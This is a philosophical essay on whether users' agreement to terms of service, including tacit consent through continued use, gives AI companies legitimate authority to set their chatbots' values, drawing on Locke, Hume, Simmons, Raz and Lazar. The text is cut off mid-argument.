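# Consent and Terms of Service as a Source of Legitimacy for AI Values

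## Consent, legitimacy and the values built into AI systems

Companies that build AI chatbots decide what the chatbots will say, what they will refuse and which considerations take priority when they conflict. The companies usually ask users to agree to a contract, the terms of service, before using the chatbot. One defence of their power to make these decisions is that, by agreeing to the terms, users also accept the values built into the system and the companies' right to set them.

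The argument draws on an old tradition. John Locke based the authority of government on the consent of the governed. Consent can also make private acts legitimate. It separates borrowing from stealing, as Singh (2022) points out in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*. Whether it can legitimize a chatbot's values depends on what counts as consent and what exactly the user agrees to.

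### How values enter an AI system

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a very large number of examples. The AI company shapes the model's embedded values, meaning its priorities and refusals, at several points. During training, developers adjust the model to make some kinds of answer more likely than others. Some companies describe how the model should act in a behaviour document. One example is *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic says directly shapes the behaviour of its model, Claude. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses the text to produce artificial training data and to rank candidate responses. A business that builds a product on Claude can then add standing instructions, called the system prompt, which the user may not be able to see. In Anthropic's example, an airline might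 instruct Claude not to discuss the weather, so that customers do not mistake its remarks for advice about delays. The AI company can also run filters and monitoring around the model, which can block answers it would otherwise give.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user or business can override, from defaults, which they can change. For example, a user can have the chatbot insult her for fun, but no user can turn off the rule against helping with a bomb. In tests that OpenAI published in March 2026, GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, so even a user who had agreed to the whole document would not have agreed to everything the models do.

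A user might ask an AI model for a thrilling short story about two 14-year-olds who shoplift expensive gadgets, with no moral lesson. One company could reasonably want its model to write the story as requested, since fiction about wrongdoing is common and readers can judge for themselves. Another could reasonably prefer that the model decline or give the theft consequences, because the story makes crime by children look glamorous.

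*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) included this request among more than 300,000 that force a choice between two values. The researchers put the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a given value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. The Claude models consistently prioritised ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini leaned towards emotional depth and the OpenAI and xAI models towards efficiency. The count is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would notice a difference, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke conflict and rewrote many of them to push harder towards one side. A Claude model also did the scoring, and newer models have since replaced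 those tested. The differences between companies are more informative, because they suggest that users who choose a provider are also choosing which values the model favours.

OpenAI accepts that somebody has to make such choices, writing of ethical questions that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make". For example, under its Model Spec, a model asked for a business plan for a tobacco company should write the plan, and opening the answer with ethical questions about tobacco counts as a violation. A company with different views on public health could have chosen the opposite.

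### The right to decide

At present the company makes these choices, which raises the question of what gives it the right to do so. Philosophers call this legitimacy, the moral right of a decision-maker to hold and use its power. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) apply the concept to automated decision systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores defendants before trial. They define power broadly, as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests, and they include the firms that design a system among those who hold it. A chatbot that writes stories is a much milder case than a bail algorithm, but one of their examples is a trial of a ChatGPT-based assistant on British government websites, which they think gave OpenAI a worrying degree of control over how the public deals with the state.

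Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a company has the right to choose its AI system's values, and people can hold this belief when it is false. The sociologist Max Weber held that every system of authority rests on a belief of this kind, and many social scientists have followed him in studying legitimacy by asking what the public thinks. Stone and Mittelstadt object that the public can be mistaken, as it was about Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which all had good reputations until their misconduct came to light. They also cite research in which people grow less willing to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life, so people might accept a popular chatbot out of habit. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, because companies depend on public support and may change their conduct to keep it. But a survey in which most users liked a chatbot's values would not show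 that the company had any right to choose them.

Stone and Mittelstadt also hold that being able to make good decisions does not give someone the right to make them. In their example, a skilled investor has a friend who spends on impulse. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but still has no right to manage it. The example separates who may decide from how they decide and for what ends, a distinction Stone and Mittelstadt take from the philosopher Seth Lazar. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar uses "legitimacy" for power that follows proper procedures and "authority" for the right to exercise it. His "authority" is roughly what Stone and Mittelstadt call "legitimacy".

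Some philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Richard Arneson, reject the separation. They tie the legitimacy of power to how well it achieves the right ends compared with the feasible alternatives. If they are correct, a company that chose its model's values well enough would not need anyone's consent, through terms of service or otherwise. The example of the friend's savings makes that hard to accept for personal choices. It is easier to accept where the stakes are high, and Stone and Mittelstadt concede that a strong enough purpose can justify even the use of illegitimate power. The apartheid government of South Africa had no right to rule, but it had good reason to enforce the law against murder. By the same reasoning, a company may make its model refuse to help with a bomb whether or not the user agreed to the refusal. Consent matters more where reasonable people differ, as in the shoplifting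 story.

### What consent is

Consent is an appealing source of legitimacy because it starts from the freedom of the person subject to power. If she chose to give up some control over her own affairs, the resulting power extends her freedom rather than simply intruding on it.

The philosopher A. John Simmons defined consent in a 1976 article on political obligation. *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* quotes his definition, under which a person who consents gives someone else "a special right to act" in matters that she alone would ordinarily decide. A homeowner gives a plumber this kind of right when she lets him into her kitchen, because nobody else could have let him in. Simmons distinguishes consenting, which people do chiefly to authorise what someone else will do, from promising, which they do chiefly to take on an obligation.

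Simmons treats consent as an act and approval as an attitude, and either can occur without the other. A committee member may vote for a proposal she dislikes because she would be embarrassed to dissent alone. A user may admire a chatbot's values without having granted anyone the right to set them. A person can consent without words, by raising a hand or, under conditions that Simmons spelled out, by staying silent.

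Raz defined consent in 1986 by what the consenting person believes. As *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* sets out, she consents by any behaviour, including a failure to act, if she believes:

- that the behaviour will change another person's normative situation, meaning what that person may or must do;
- that it will do so because she acts with this belief; and
- that those who observe it will understand it in this way.

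Raz illustrates the definition with a park where a notice at the gate warns that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. A visitor who walks in to enjoy the park, with no particular wish to take on obligations, can still have consented, because she knew that entering would bind her to the rules. A person who clicks "I agree" just to reach a chatbot could consent in the same way, provided she believes that the click changes what the company may do. If she sees the button as just another step to reach the service, her click is not consent under Raz's definition.

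Raz also holds, against Simmons, that people can consent to someone's having a position as well as to someone's actions. This matters for AI companies because they would need a continuing right to decide a model's values, which looks more like a position than like permission for a single act.

### Five conditions of valid consent

A person can appear to consent without giving valid consent. Stone and Mittelstadt require consent to be informed and voluntary, while Singh lists nine criteria, including visibility, freedom from coercion, true beliefs and honesty from the party receiving consent. Five conditions cover most of these requirements.

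Consent requires a sign of agreement, so a permission that exists only in someone's head is not enough. Lazar describes an owner who lets a friend use her car while she is abroad. A neighbour who sees the friend about to drive off cannot tell the loan from a theft, and has reason to stop him, unless the owner has told the neighbour or handed over the keys.

A user must also know what she is agreeing to. A patient who signs a form for a knee examination, without being told that the surgeon plans to replace the joint, has not consented to the replacement. Values built into an AI system make this condition hard to meet, even for a careful reader. Zhang and colleagues gave three AI models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and had them judge whether particular answers complied with it. Any two models agreed only about 70% of the time, and much of the disagreement came from different interpretations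 of the text. Human readers might agree more often, but the wording can evidently be interpreted in several ways, and a user who has studied it may still be unable to predict the answers she will get.

Consent is voluntary only if there is a reasonable alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a family for whom the only school that doesn't sort applicants by algorithm is too far away to be practical. The parents' agreement to the algorithm does little to justify its use. People with less money tend to have fewer alternatives, so consent is weakest as a justification for power over those who are already badly off. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best legitimate low-stakes systems, which a person could reasonably do without.

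The scope of consent is what the agreement covers. Someone who lends a car for the weekend has not agreed to let the borrower keep it for a month or sell it. Handing over the keys does not show that the owner agreed to either.

The last condition is standing, which means that people can consent only to what is theirs to give away. Singh gives the example of Alice, who wants to post a photograph of herself with friends. She can agree only to her own appearance in it, so she needs her friends' agreement as well.

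### What a user might be agreeing to

Three invented people show how differently these conditions can apply. Ana downloads a chatbot at home and clicks "I agree". Ben uses the same chatbot because his employer requires it. Carla has never opened it, but other people discuss her with it and ask it to judge her.

Ana's click could give the company permission to use her data. Online consent has mostly been about data use, under a doctrine called "notice and choice" that Singh traces to Alan Westin's 1967 work on privacy. The company discloses what it will do with personal information and asks the person to agree. Critics doubt that users can work out what happens to their information afterwards. Even a perfect agreement on data would not settle who should choose the chatbot's values.

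She might also accept the answers themselves, including the values in them. If she asks for the shoplifting story and the chatbot adds a moral, she could have expected it, much as a diner who orders the set menu accepts what the cook sends out. She can also stop reading.

Users who agree to data use or to particular answers do not give the company the much broader right to decide what values its AI has. That right would cover choices the company has yet to make, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways. On Lazar's account, consenting makes a particular act permissible, while authorising a decision-maker also gives its decisions some weight because it made them. A properly appointed litter constable's order, for example, is a reason to pick up a wrapper whatever one thinks of the order. The legitimacy of embedded values depends on the company having this right to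 decide. What Ana accepted depends partly on how the company worded its documents.

A company could reply that it needs no such grant, because businesses are ordinarily free to choose how their products behave. Stone and Mittelstadt partly agree. They assume that powers the law has already made legitimate, such as an employer's power to hire, need no fresh justification, and they ask for one only where technology creates a new relation of power or changes an old one. The dispute is then over whether a chatbot's answers give the company a new kind of influence over people or only a new product to sell. Simmons's formula makes this dispute hard to settle by consent. Ana can give the company rights only over matters that she alone may decide, such as what she reads and whose advice she follows, and what the chatbot tells other people is not one of them.

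Ben clicks the same button as Ana, but he might lose his job if he refused, so his consent may not be voluntary. If his employer built the tool on Claude, the employer also had to accept Anthropic's usage policies and may have written a system prompt that Ben cannot read. He then works under choices made by both Anthropic and his employer, and may know little about either's choices.

Carla never clicked to accept any terms. A letting agent pastes her rental application into the chatbot and asks whether she looks like a reliable tenant. The answer may depend on what the company trained the model to weigh, such as whether a gap in employment counts against an applicant. Anthropic's constitution distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from third parties like Carla, whose interests Claude should consider but who give it no instructions. A model that follows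 this guidance may well treat Carla considerately, but she has had no say in what counts as considerate treatment, and neither the letting agent nor Ana had any obvious standing to agree to it for her.

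## The argument that agreeing to the terms is enough

Carla never agreed to anything, so an argument from agreement has trouble reaching her. For Ana, who clicked "I agree" and could have used something else, the argument is much stronger. It has five steps:

1. A company may decide what product it offers, and nobody is entitled to have it on different terms.
2. Adults may buy products that carry values, such as a partisan newspaper or a place at a religious school.
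3. Nobody has to use a particular chatbot. Anyone who dislikes its values can choose another or do without.
4. A person who freely accepts an offer has no complaint about receiving what the company offered.
5. So a user who accepts the terms has no complaint about the chatbot's values.

Parents who choose a Catholic school can hardly object that it teaches Catholicism. The same reasoning seems to apply to people who choose a chatbot, since its values are part of what the company sells. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes value alignment, or making a model act on chosen values, as a "market differentiator" for established AI companies.

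In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) defended a general version of the idea that free acceptance removes grounds for complaint. He imagines a million basketball fans who each pay an extra 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play. Chamberlain ends up $250,000 richer, but Nozick sees no injustice in this because every fan chose to pay. According to LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, the principle is that a distribution of goods, even a very unequal one, is just if free exchange among consenting adults produced it from a just starting position. An AI company could similarly describe its influence as the sum of millions of separate decisions to use its chatbot.

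Nozick also pictured a society in which people join communities with very different ways of life and leave those that turn out not to benefit them (Essential Scholars, 2023). A community could impose rules that Nozick would never have let a state impose, because its members had chosen to join. By this reasoning, a company could give its chatbot strict or eccentric values as long as users remained free to leave. Critics dispute both Nozick's undemanding standard for a voluntary choice and his view that people outside an exchange have no complaint about it.

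The American doctrine of notice and choice relies on a similar idea. Its rationale, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), is that consumers who disagree with the terms can stop using the service.

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) applies part of this reasoning to AI. Steingrüber and Baum argue that an assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its developer's values does not coerce the user if she can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop herself. They compare her to a customer of a vegan supermarket, or a member of a bowling club that does not let men wear skirts. But if everyone had to shop through that one assistant, the developer might be coercing her, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting what she can do with her bank account.

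Steingrüber and Baum largely set authority aside, because they understand it as a right to issue commands, and an assistant that declines a request is not commanding anyone. They do not claim that the user's agreement gives the developer any authority. Their examples support the modest conclusion that a user who can easily leave is not being coerced.

The five-step argument has a similar limit, since Ana could have no complaint even if she never gave the company a right to decide the chatbot's values. The reply that a business needs no such right works only if training a chatbot is relevantly like editing a newspaper, which doesn't require a mandate from the readers.

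### Alignment as a way of governing users

Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, argues that the real target of alignment is the user, though AI companies usually present it as a way of controlling the model. When a company trains Claude to refuse to give instructions for making a bomb, it removes an option from the person who wanted them. The company also affects how users can treat other people. In another of his examples, someone sets up GPT-4 to catfish a stranger, deceiving him online with a false identity. A model that refuses protects the stranger from the user, as a law against fraud might.

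Lazar defines governing as settling the norms of an institution or community, putting them into practice and enforcing them if necessary. A company governs in this sense when it decides what its chatbot will help people do to one another. Lazar thinks the model governs too, because the principles it learns are so ambiguous that it has to work out much of how to apply them itself.

Like Stone and Mittelstadt, Lazar denies that good results give anyone a right to power. Suppose one person has power over three others and uses it wisely. If nothing compels her to keep using it wisely, the others are still at risk. If she alone decides what counts as wise, and they disagree but cannot hold her to account, they are not her equals and have no control over the rules they live under. Lazar's objection rests on equality and collective self-determination (a community's control over the terms of its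 shared life) as well as individual freedom.

Lazar illustrates this with the Facebook Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. He finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But Facebook gave the board its role unilaterally, so he concludes that it has no authority to govern. He thinks such authority must come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures, except in emergencies.

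### Pre-Emptopolis

A company might reply that it never orders its users to do anything. Lazar answers this with a thought experiment about Pre-Emptopolis, an imaginary online world where most of the inhabitants spend most of their time. Its designers have made every forbidden act impossible. Inhabitants can't hit each other or steal virtual property, and language models block any message that breaks the designers' rules. Meta's Horizon virtual world already does this on a small scale by preventing one user's avatar from entering another's personal space.

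Pre-Emptopolis has no laws, and its designers need no threats, because its inhabitants cannot disobey. It still seems reasonable to ask what gives the designers the right to decide which acts are possible, a question that would not arise if authority were only a right to give orders and punish people who ignore them. Lazar finds the arrangement deeply suspect if the designers are a private company. He concludes that questions of authority arise whenever someone settles the norms for others, including by removing options in advance. This undercuts Steingrüber and Baum's reason for setting authority aside. The developer of the assistant that will not buy meat has made a decision that affects what the user can do, even though the assistant issues no command.

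The thought experiment is less conclusive about chatbots, because Pre-Emptopolis also takes up most of its inhabitants' lives. A chess app makes illegal moves impossible, and nobody asks what gives its developer the right to forbid them. If people visited Pre-Emptopolis for an hour on Saturdays, its designers would look more like game developers than rulers. Much of the worry seems to come from how much of the inhabitants' lives the designers control, and a chatbot controls very little of a user's life when it declines to write one story.

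In *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, a response to Lazar's lectures, Jørgensen (2023) points out that law, too, removes options in advance. Some options, such as getting married or having a line of credit, exist only because an institution provides them. Whoever runs the institution can deny people these options by excluding them. American women, for example, could not get credit in their own name until 1974. General abilities such as speaking and writing are much harder to block. In 2022, Chinese protesters got past online filters by posting long blocks of text that repeated the words for "good", "yes" and "correct".

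If the chatbot refuses to write a story about shoplifting, Ana can reword her request or write the story herself. But if a government made a chatbot the only way to apply for a benefit, a refusal could leave someone unable to apply.

### The freedom to leave

Lazar also considers the objection that people who dislike a service can go elsewhere. He replies, in part, that other people's choices can make a refusal pointless. MacInnes's *Algorithms and the justification of power* reports an example from one of Lazar's seminars, in which people who avoid Twitter still have to live with any polarisation it causes. If a person will suffer a system's effects whether or not she uses it, her acceptance shows only that she would rather have its benefits as well. This reply is persuasive about effects on public debate, but much less so about Ana's story, which affects almost nobody else.

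Users also need a reasonable alternative if they are to leave. Lazar thinks that few people could give up online services, and that a choice between two awful services gives neither of them authority. Whether chatbot users have good alternatives depends on the market. But Lazar also argues that a reasonable alternative must itself have proper authority and fair procedures, so consent cannot replace those standards. He thinks it unjust for a company to defend a badly run service by pointing to a responsible competitor, which bears the burden of behaving well.

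These replies seem to assume, without proving it, that chatbot companies resemble governments more than restaurants. The demand for proper authority makes sense only if they do. People choose between restaurants even though none has a democratic mandate, and a steakhouse is easier to defend when there is a vegetarian restaurant next door.

Lazar has another reply that would apply even in a perfect market. A company that tells its users to take it or leave it gives them no share in deciding the rules, and he does not regard this as a relationship between equals. He thinks authority would be better supported if people had real opportunities to resist the rules and chose not to. But few readers feel demeaned when a newspaper makes them the same offer. The reply is stronger where the rules affect how people live together.

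### Newspaper or government

A newspaper subscriber pays in advance for editorials that nobody has written yet, and accepts that the editor will choose them. Ana's agreement could likewise cover decisions the company has not yet made. But the subscriber gives the editor discretion only over what she herself receives. Even a million subscriptions would not give the editor a right to set rules for how subscribers treat one another.

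Over time, an AI company's discretion can also spread to matters that the user never considered. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes an "autonomy trap", in which one act of consent can enable systems that later limit a person's choices in areas far from the original one. Ana might sign up for help with recipes. Two years later, the same company's assistant orders her groceries, and a value that once changed the wording of a recipe now affects whether she can easily buy meat. A newspaper's opinions can also change in two years, but it does not take on new tasks for its readers.

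Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, places AI companies closer to governments, arguing that private companies govern when they set rules for what people can say and find out. He cites the legal scholar Rory Van Loo, who holds that companies can adopt fairer procedures but their authority still does not come from the consent of the governed. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, so his argument bears more on whether the public will accept this power than on whether the companies have a right to it.

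Lazar's examples of refusals also do not settle whether an AI company governs its users. A locksmith who will not teach a stranger to break into houses removes an option and protects other people, but he is not governing anyone. Scale matters at least as much as the refusal itself, because the stranger can try another locksmith, whereas an AI company can change what its chatbot will do for all its users at once.

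Lazar accepts that the stakes are lower than with a state, since losing a Google account is nothing like being sent to war. He still considers them high because online systems reach into friendships, families and romantic relationships, which liberal states mostly leave alone, and because a handful of executives control the most powerful systems.

Jørgensen suggests starting instead with the options people need to avoid oppression. On that approach, the chatbot resembles a newspaper, or perhaps an opinionated tutor, in most of what Ana does with it at home. It is more like a government when people depend on it to get housing, work or public services. The same model can serve both kinds of use, so each use has to be compared separately.

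### Low stakes and high stakes

Stone and Mittelstadt similarly accept consent as a justification only for low-stakes systems, and they think that other kinds of power need other justifications. A defendant cannot decline the court's risk-assessment software. Someone who needs a loan cannot avoid automated scoring if every lender uses it. People may not even know that such a system is assessing them, in which case they cannot consent to it.

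Applied to chatbots, this would let Ana's consent count for the shoplifting story, but not for a decision about whether someone gets a home. But a company may train one model for both purposes. It could then rely on consent for the first use and would need another justification for the second, even though the values came from the same training.

The stakes are also hard to measure one user at a time. If a chatbot's answers about tax policy lean slightly in one direction, the effect on Ana is trivial, but Lazar points out that such effects can add up to considerable power when a system reaches enough people. Every user could agree to something minor while the company gained political influence that none of them had considered.

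A follower of Nozick could object that people often consent to high-stakes things. A patient can validly consent to heart surgery even if she would probably die without it, so high stakes alone cannot invalidate consent. But the surgeon has to explain the operation first, and the patient's consent covers only that operation on her. An AI company that relies on its terms claims continuing discretion over what its model does for everyone, and when Ana clicks the button, she may know nothing about how the company will use that discretion.

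## Whether using a service counts as tacit consent

Ana clicked "I agree" once, when she signed up. Suppose a year later the company emails her to say that new terms will apply from 1 March, and that anyone who uses the chatbot after that date accepts them. Under these terms, the chatbot will stop writing stories about children who commit crimes and get away with it. Ana doesn't reply, and on 2 March she asks the chatbot for a soup recipe.

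A user who says nothing about a new policy and keeps using the service has consented to it only tacitly, if at all. Philosophers developed the idea of tacit consent mainly to explain the authority of governments, because hardly anyone has expressly agreed to obey one.

### Locke's highway

In his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke (1690) argues that nobody can come under another person's political power without consenting to it. He also argues that a father cannot consent for his son, who will be as free as his father when he grows up, so each generation has to consent for itself.

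In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) explains a difficulty for Locke. If a government is legitimate only when everyone under it has consented, a few people who hold out can make it illegitimate. Locke therefore needed an act of consent that practically everyone performs.

In section 119 of the Second Treatise, Locke claims that anyone who owns or enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws for as long as the enjoyment lasts. The person may own land there, take a room for a week or simply travel along the highway, so in effect being in the country is enough.

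Simmons points out that if living somewhere counts as consent, every government has the consent of its people, even a bad one. Treating all use of a chatbot as consent has the same problem, because the company would have its users' consent however bad the chatbot's values were.

Locke thought tacit consent binds a person less than express consent does. A person who expressly joins a commonwealth becomes a member for good, unless the government collapses or formally releases him. A landowner who has consented only tacitly can sell his land and join another commonwealth, because his obligation ends when he gives up the land. Locke compares people who merely live under a government to a man staying with another family. The guest must follow the house rules during his stay, but he does not become the householder's subject.

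On this model, Ana's continued use would bind her to the company's rules only while she used the chatbot. It would not obviously give the company a right to make those rules. A dinner guest who takes off her shoes at the door accepts a house rule, but her hosts were entitled to make it before she arrived. Similarly, the government already has jurisdiction over the road that Locke's traveller uses. According to section 120, it acquired that jurisdiction when earlier owners joined the commonwealth and brought their land with them. The traveller's tacit consent brings him under an authority that other people created by express consent. An AI company owns its service, but it has no founding members who gave such consent.

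### Hume's ship

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, calls consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but thinks it has hardly ever existed. He asks whether a poor peasant is free to leave his country when he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. He writes that we might as well claim a man freely accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, although others carried him aboard while he slept and he would drown if he left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), Hume based the duty to obey on the usefulness of a system of laws instead.

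Hume has another objection, which would apply even if leaving were easy. A person can tacitly consent only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people believe they owe allegiance to their prince by birth, so it would be absurd to treat their staying as consent. When subjects do come to accept a new ruler, it is because he has held power for so long that they think he has a right to it, so their acceptance cannot be the source of that right.

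Many users could be in the same position. If Ana assumes companies may change their chatbots whenever they like, she will keep using the chatbot after a change without thinking anyone needed her permission.

Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Ana resembles the foreigner more than the peasant, since she chose the chatbot as an adult and could have read the terms first. But she learned about the new policy only after a year, so she is more like a passenger who willingly boards a ship for Lisbon and later hears that the captain has decided to sail to Brazil. Staying on board may count as agreeing to the new destination if the ship is still in harbour, but not in the middle of the Atlantic, where she would drown if she left.

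### Silence at a board meeting

Simmons rejects Locke's account of tacit consent but thinks that real tacit consent is fairly common outside politics. He imagines a company chairman, Jones, who announces at a board meeting that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday. Jones asks whether there are any objections, and nobody speaks. The board members' silence gives him a right to move the meeting, which he did not have before, and obliges them to attend on Tuesday. For Simmons, "tacit" describes how people express their consent, and tacit consent binds them as fully as express consent does.

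He thinks that silence counts as consent only if:

1. the situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this;
2. the person has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how to do it;
3. the person knows when that period ends;
4. objecting is reasonably easy; and
5. objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

The first three conditions exclude people who stay silent because they are asleep, do not know the procedure or think they have longer to decide. The fourth excludes people who cannot easily object. If the board's traditions required objectors to perform a perfect back handspring, most members would stay silent even if they disagreed with the proposal. The fifth excludes people who would suffer too much for objecting, for example if Jones were also the local magistrate and imprisoned objectors. A member who stays silent because Jones might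 otherwise refuse him a lift to the station has still consented, because that consequence is minor.

Living in a country usually fails these conditions, because nobody presents most residents with a choice. Plato's *Crito* describes a possible exception, in which Socrates imagines the laws of Athens reminding him that any adult citizen who disliked them could take his property and leave. The philosopher Joseph Tussman argued that a formal choice like this would make staying a sign of consent, and that the choice would be voluntary even though emigrating is unpleasant. Simmons doubts this. A state could pay the fares of people too poor to leave, but it could not help them take their homes, families and friends with them. Emigrating might be at least a small disaster for most people, and in that case staying would fail the fifth condition even after a formal choice.

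An AI company is in a much better position than a state to obtain consent, because it can email every user a choice and few people would lose their home or friends by changing chatbots. Simmons's reasons for doubting that citizens have consented to their governments therefore do not show that Ana failed to consent to the new policy.

### Using without agreeing

Simmons thinks Locke confused consent with conduct that resembles it. An act is a sign of consent if, under the conventions of the situation, it expresses an intention to consent. Raising a hand is a sign of consent when a chairman has asked for a show of hands, but not when someone is hailing a taxi.

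Simmons says that other acts only "imply consent", a confusing label because none of them is consent. Some suggest that a person would agree if asked. Others make it foolish for her to refuse, as when she lectures her friends that only an idiot would refuse to consent to the government. Still others bind her as if she had agreed. For example, a player who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's decisions, although he never agreed to do so. His duty would come from fairness to the other players, or from some other obligation that comes with taking part. On Simmons's account, Locke's highway traveller is in the same position. If he owes the government something for the road and police protection, he owes it out of fairness or gratitude rather than consent.

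A company cannot use its usage figures, however high, to show that its users have consented to its values. Ana uses the chatbot every day, which suggests that she likes it and might well accept the new policy if the company asked her. If she also tells her friends that no sensible person would use anything else, it would be odd for her to refuse. But she has not agreed to anything by liking the chatbot or recommending it.

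The political theorist Hanna Pitkin asked why Locke made so much of consent if, on his broad account, nearly everything people do counts as giving it. Locke also held that nobody can be bound to obey a tyranny, even though by his account the people living under it have consented. Pitkin concluded that for Locke the duty to obey really depends on whether the government deserves obedience, and in particular on whether it stays within the limits of the power entrusted to it.

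Simmons replies with the example of a man who promises to help a friend commit a murder and also promises to give the friend half his yearly income. Only the second promise binds him, and it does so because he made it, not because giving money away is good. The wickedness of murder prevents the first promise from binding. In the same way, Locke could hold that people have a duty to obey only if they have consented and the government is good.

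This reply shows that Locke's position is consistent, but it does less to answer Pitkin's question about why consent matters. If everyone consents automatically, consent cannot distinguish one government from another. If tacit consent to AI values were equally automatic, a company with well-chosen values would gain nothing from pointing out that Ana had kept using its chatbot, because a company with terrible values could say the same.

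### Defences of tacit consent

Some philosophers have looked for an act that reveals more about a person's choices than living in a country does. John Plamenatz suggested voting, because he thought it would be odd to claim that someone who voted for Smith did not consent to Smith's holding office. He also argued that anyone who takes part in a free election consents to the authority of whoever wins. Simmons answers that many people vote with little thought and no intention of consenting to anything. He suspects that Plamenatz confused consent with approval, which people normally do express by voting.

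Ward takes a position between the two in *Ballots as Signatures*. He argues that a vote is consent only where people generally see it that way. Where they do, a person who wants to vote without consenting has to be able to signal this to others. Ana has no obvious way to do the same. She could type "I am using this under protest" before asking for her recipe, but probably nobody with power over the policy would read it.

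Membership may be a better basis for tacit consent. Horton (1992) is sceptical of consent theories, but in *Political Obligation* he explains part of their appeal by comparing the state with sports clubs and trade unions. A club has authority over its members because they chose to join, and it would be convenient if the state's authority worked the same way. Harry Beran argued that adults who remain in a state accept membership in it, and that accepting membership includes agreeing to obey the state's rules.

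Ana signed up, so she avoids the usual objection to this argument, which is that people know what they have to do to join a club but do nothing comparable to join a state. If a tennis club introduces a dress code and a member keeps coming to play, the other members can reasonably think that she has accepted it. But many clubs also let their members vote on the rules or elect the committee that makes them. Ana has an account with the AI company but no vote, which makes her more like a non-member who pays to use the tennis courts. Such a person may have to follow the dress code, but she has not helped to give the committee its authority.

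Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by reading him as a lawyer might, treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which contrary evidence can defeat. This claim is more modest than the one Simmons attacks, and it suits an AI company well. The company cannot know what Ana thinks, but it might reasonably presume that a user who stayed after a clear notice had agreed. The presumption would fail if she could show that the email never reached her. It would be reasonable, though, only if most users who stayed after such a notice really had agreed. If most of them never read the notice, the company has no good reason to presume that Ana did.

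### What Ana has to know

Simmons would probably say that Ana does not tacitly consent on 2 March, because she is thinking about soup and he holds that nobody can consent unintentionally. Consent theory appeals to people because it protects them from acquiring obligations without knowing it, and Simmons thinks unintentional consent would remove that protection.

Raz has a less demanding view of consent. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* explains that he thinks a promise requires an intention to take on an obligation, but consent does not. On this view, Ana, like the visitor to his park, could consent while doing something else, such as asking for a recipe, provided she knew that using the chatbot after 1 March would count as accepting the policy.

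But Raz's visitor reads the rules before she goes in. If the park keeper changes the notice while she is inside, she cannot have accepted the new rules by entering, and until somebody tells her about them, she does not accept them by staying. Ana is in the same position until she reads the email.

Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, thinks that people can sometimes consent without knowing it. He changes Simmons's example so that one board member is daydreaming when Jones speaks and hears neither the announcement nor the call for objections. Edward thinks it would be quite ordinary for a colleague to tell her later that she had consented by not objecting and now has to attend. She could have listened and is responsible for not doing so. He thinks that requiring this responsibility can protect people from unwanted obligations without requiring all consent to be intentional.

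He also argues that people can agree in advance to be bound by their later silence. Someone joining a board might sign a contract under which failing to object to a clear proposal counts as consent, whatever she intends by her silence. If Ana's original terms contained a similar clause, the company could argue that she had already agreed to let her continued use count as consent.

Edward's example is convincing for a board member, who took on a job that includes listening to the chairman, but less so for Ana, who took on no such job. She may have accounts with dozens of companies, and if each emails her a long document every year, she can hardly be blamed for leaving some unread. Her responsibility depends on how much attention the notice demanded and how clearly the company pointed out what had changed. She would have little excuse for missing the change in a two-line email about children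 in stories, but a much better one if the company had put it on the ninth page of an attachment.

An advance agreement also has limits. The board's clause still protects members from surprise because it covers proposals that the chairman makes clearly and opens to objection. A clause that let the company change anything without telling Ana would remove this protection. Edward concedes that some obligations may be too serious to arise from unintentional consent.

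### The new terms, condition by condition

Simmons's first condition fails if Ana never saw the email, perhaps because it went to her spam folder. It also fails if she read the email but thought it was only announcing a change. When a bus company announces a new timetable, passengers who board the next bus don't think they have agreed to it. The AI company could check whether Ana opened the email, but that would be weak evidence that she understood it as a request for consent. It would have better evidence if the chatbot had shown her the new policy before she could ask for her recipe. If she also had to click a button accepting the policy, her consent would be express rather than tacit.

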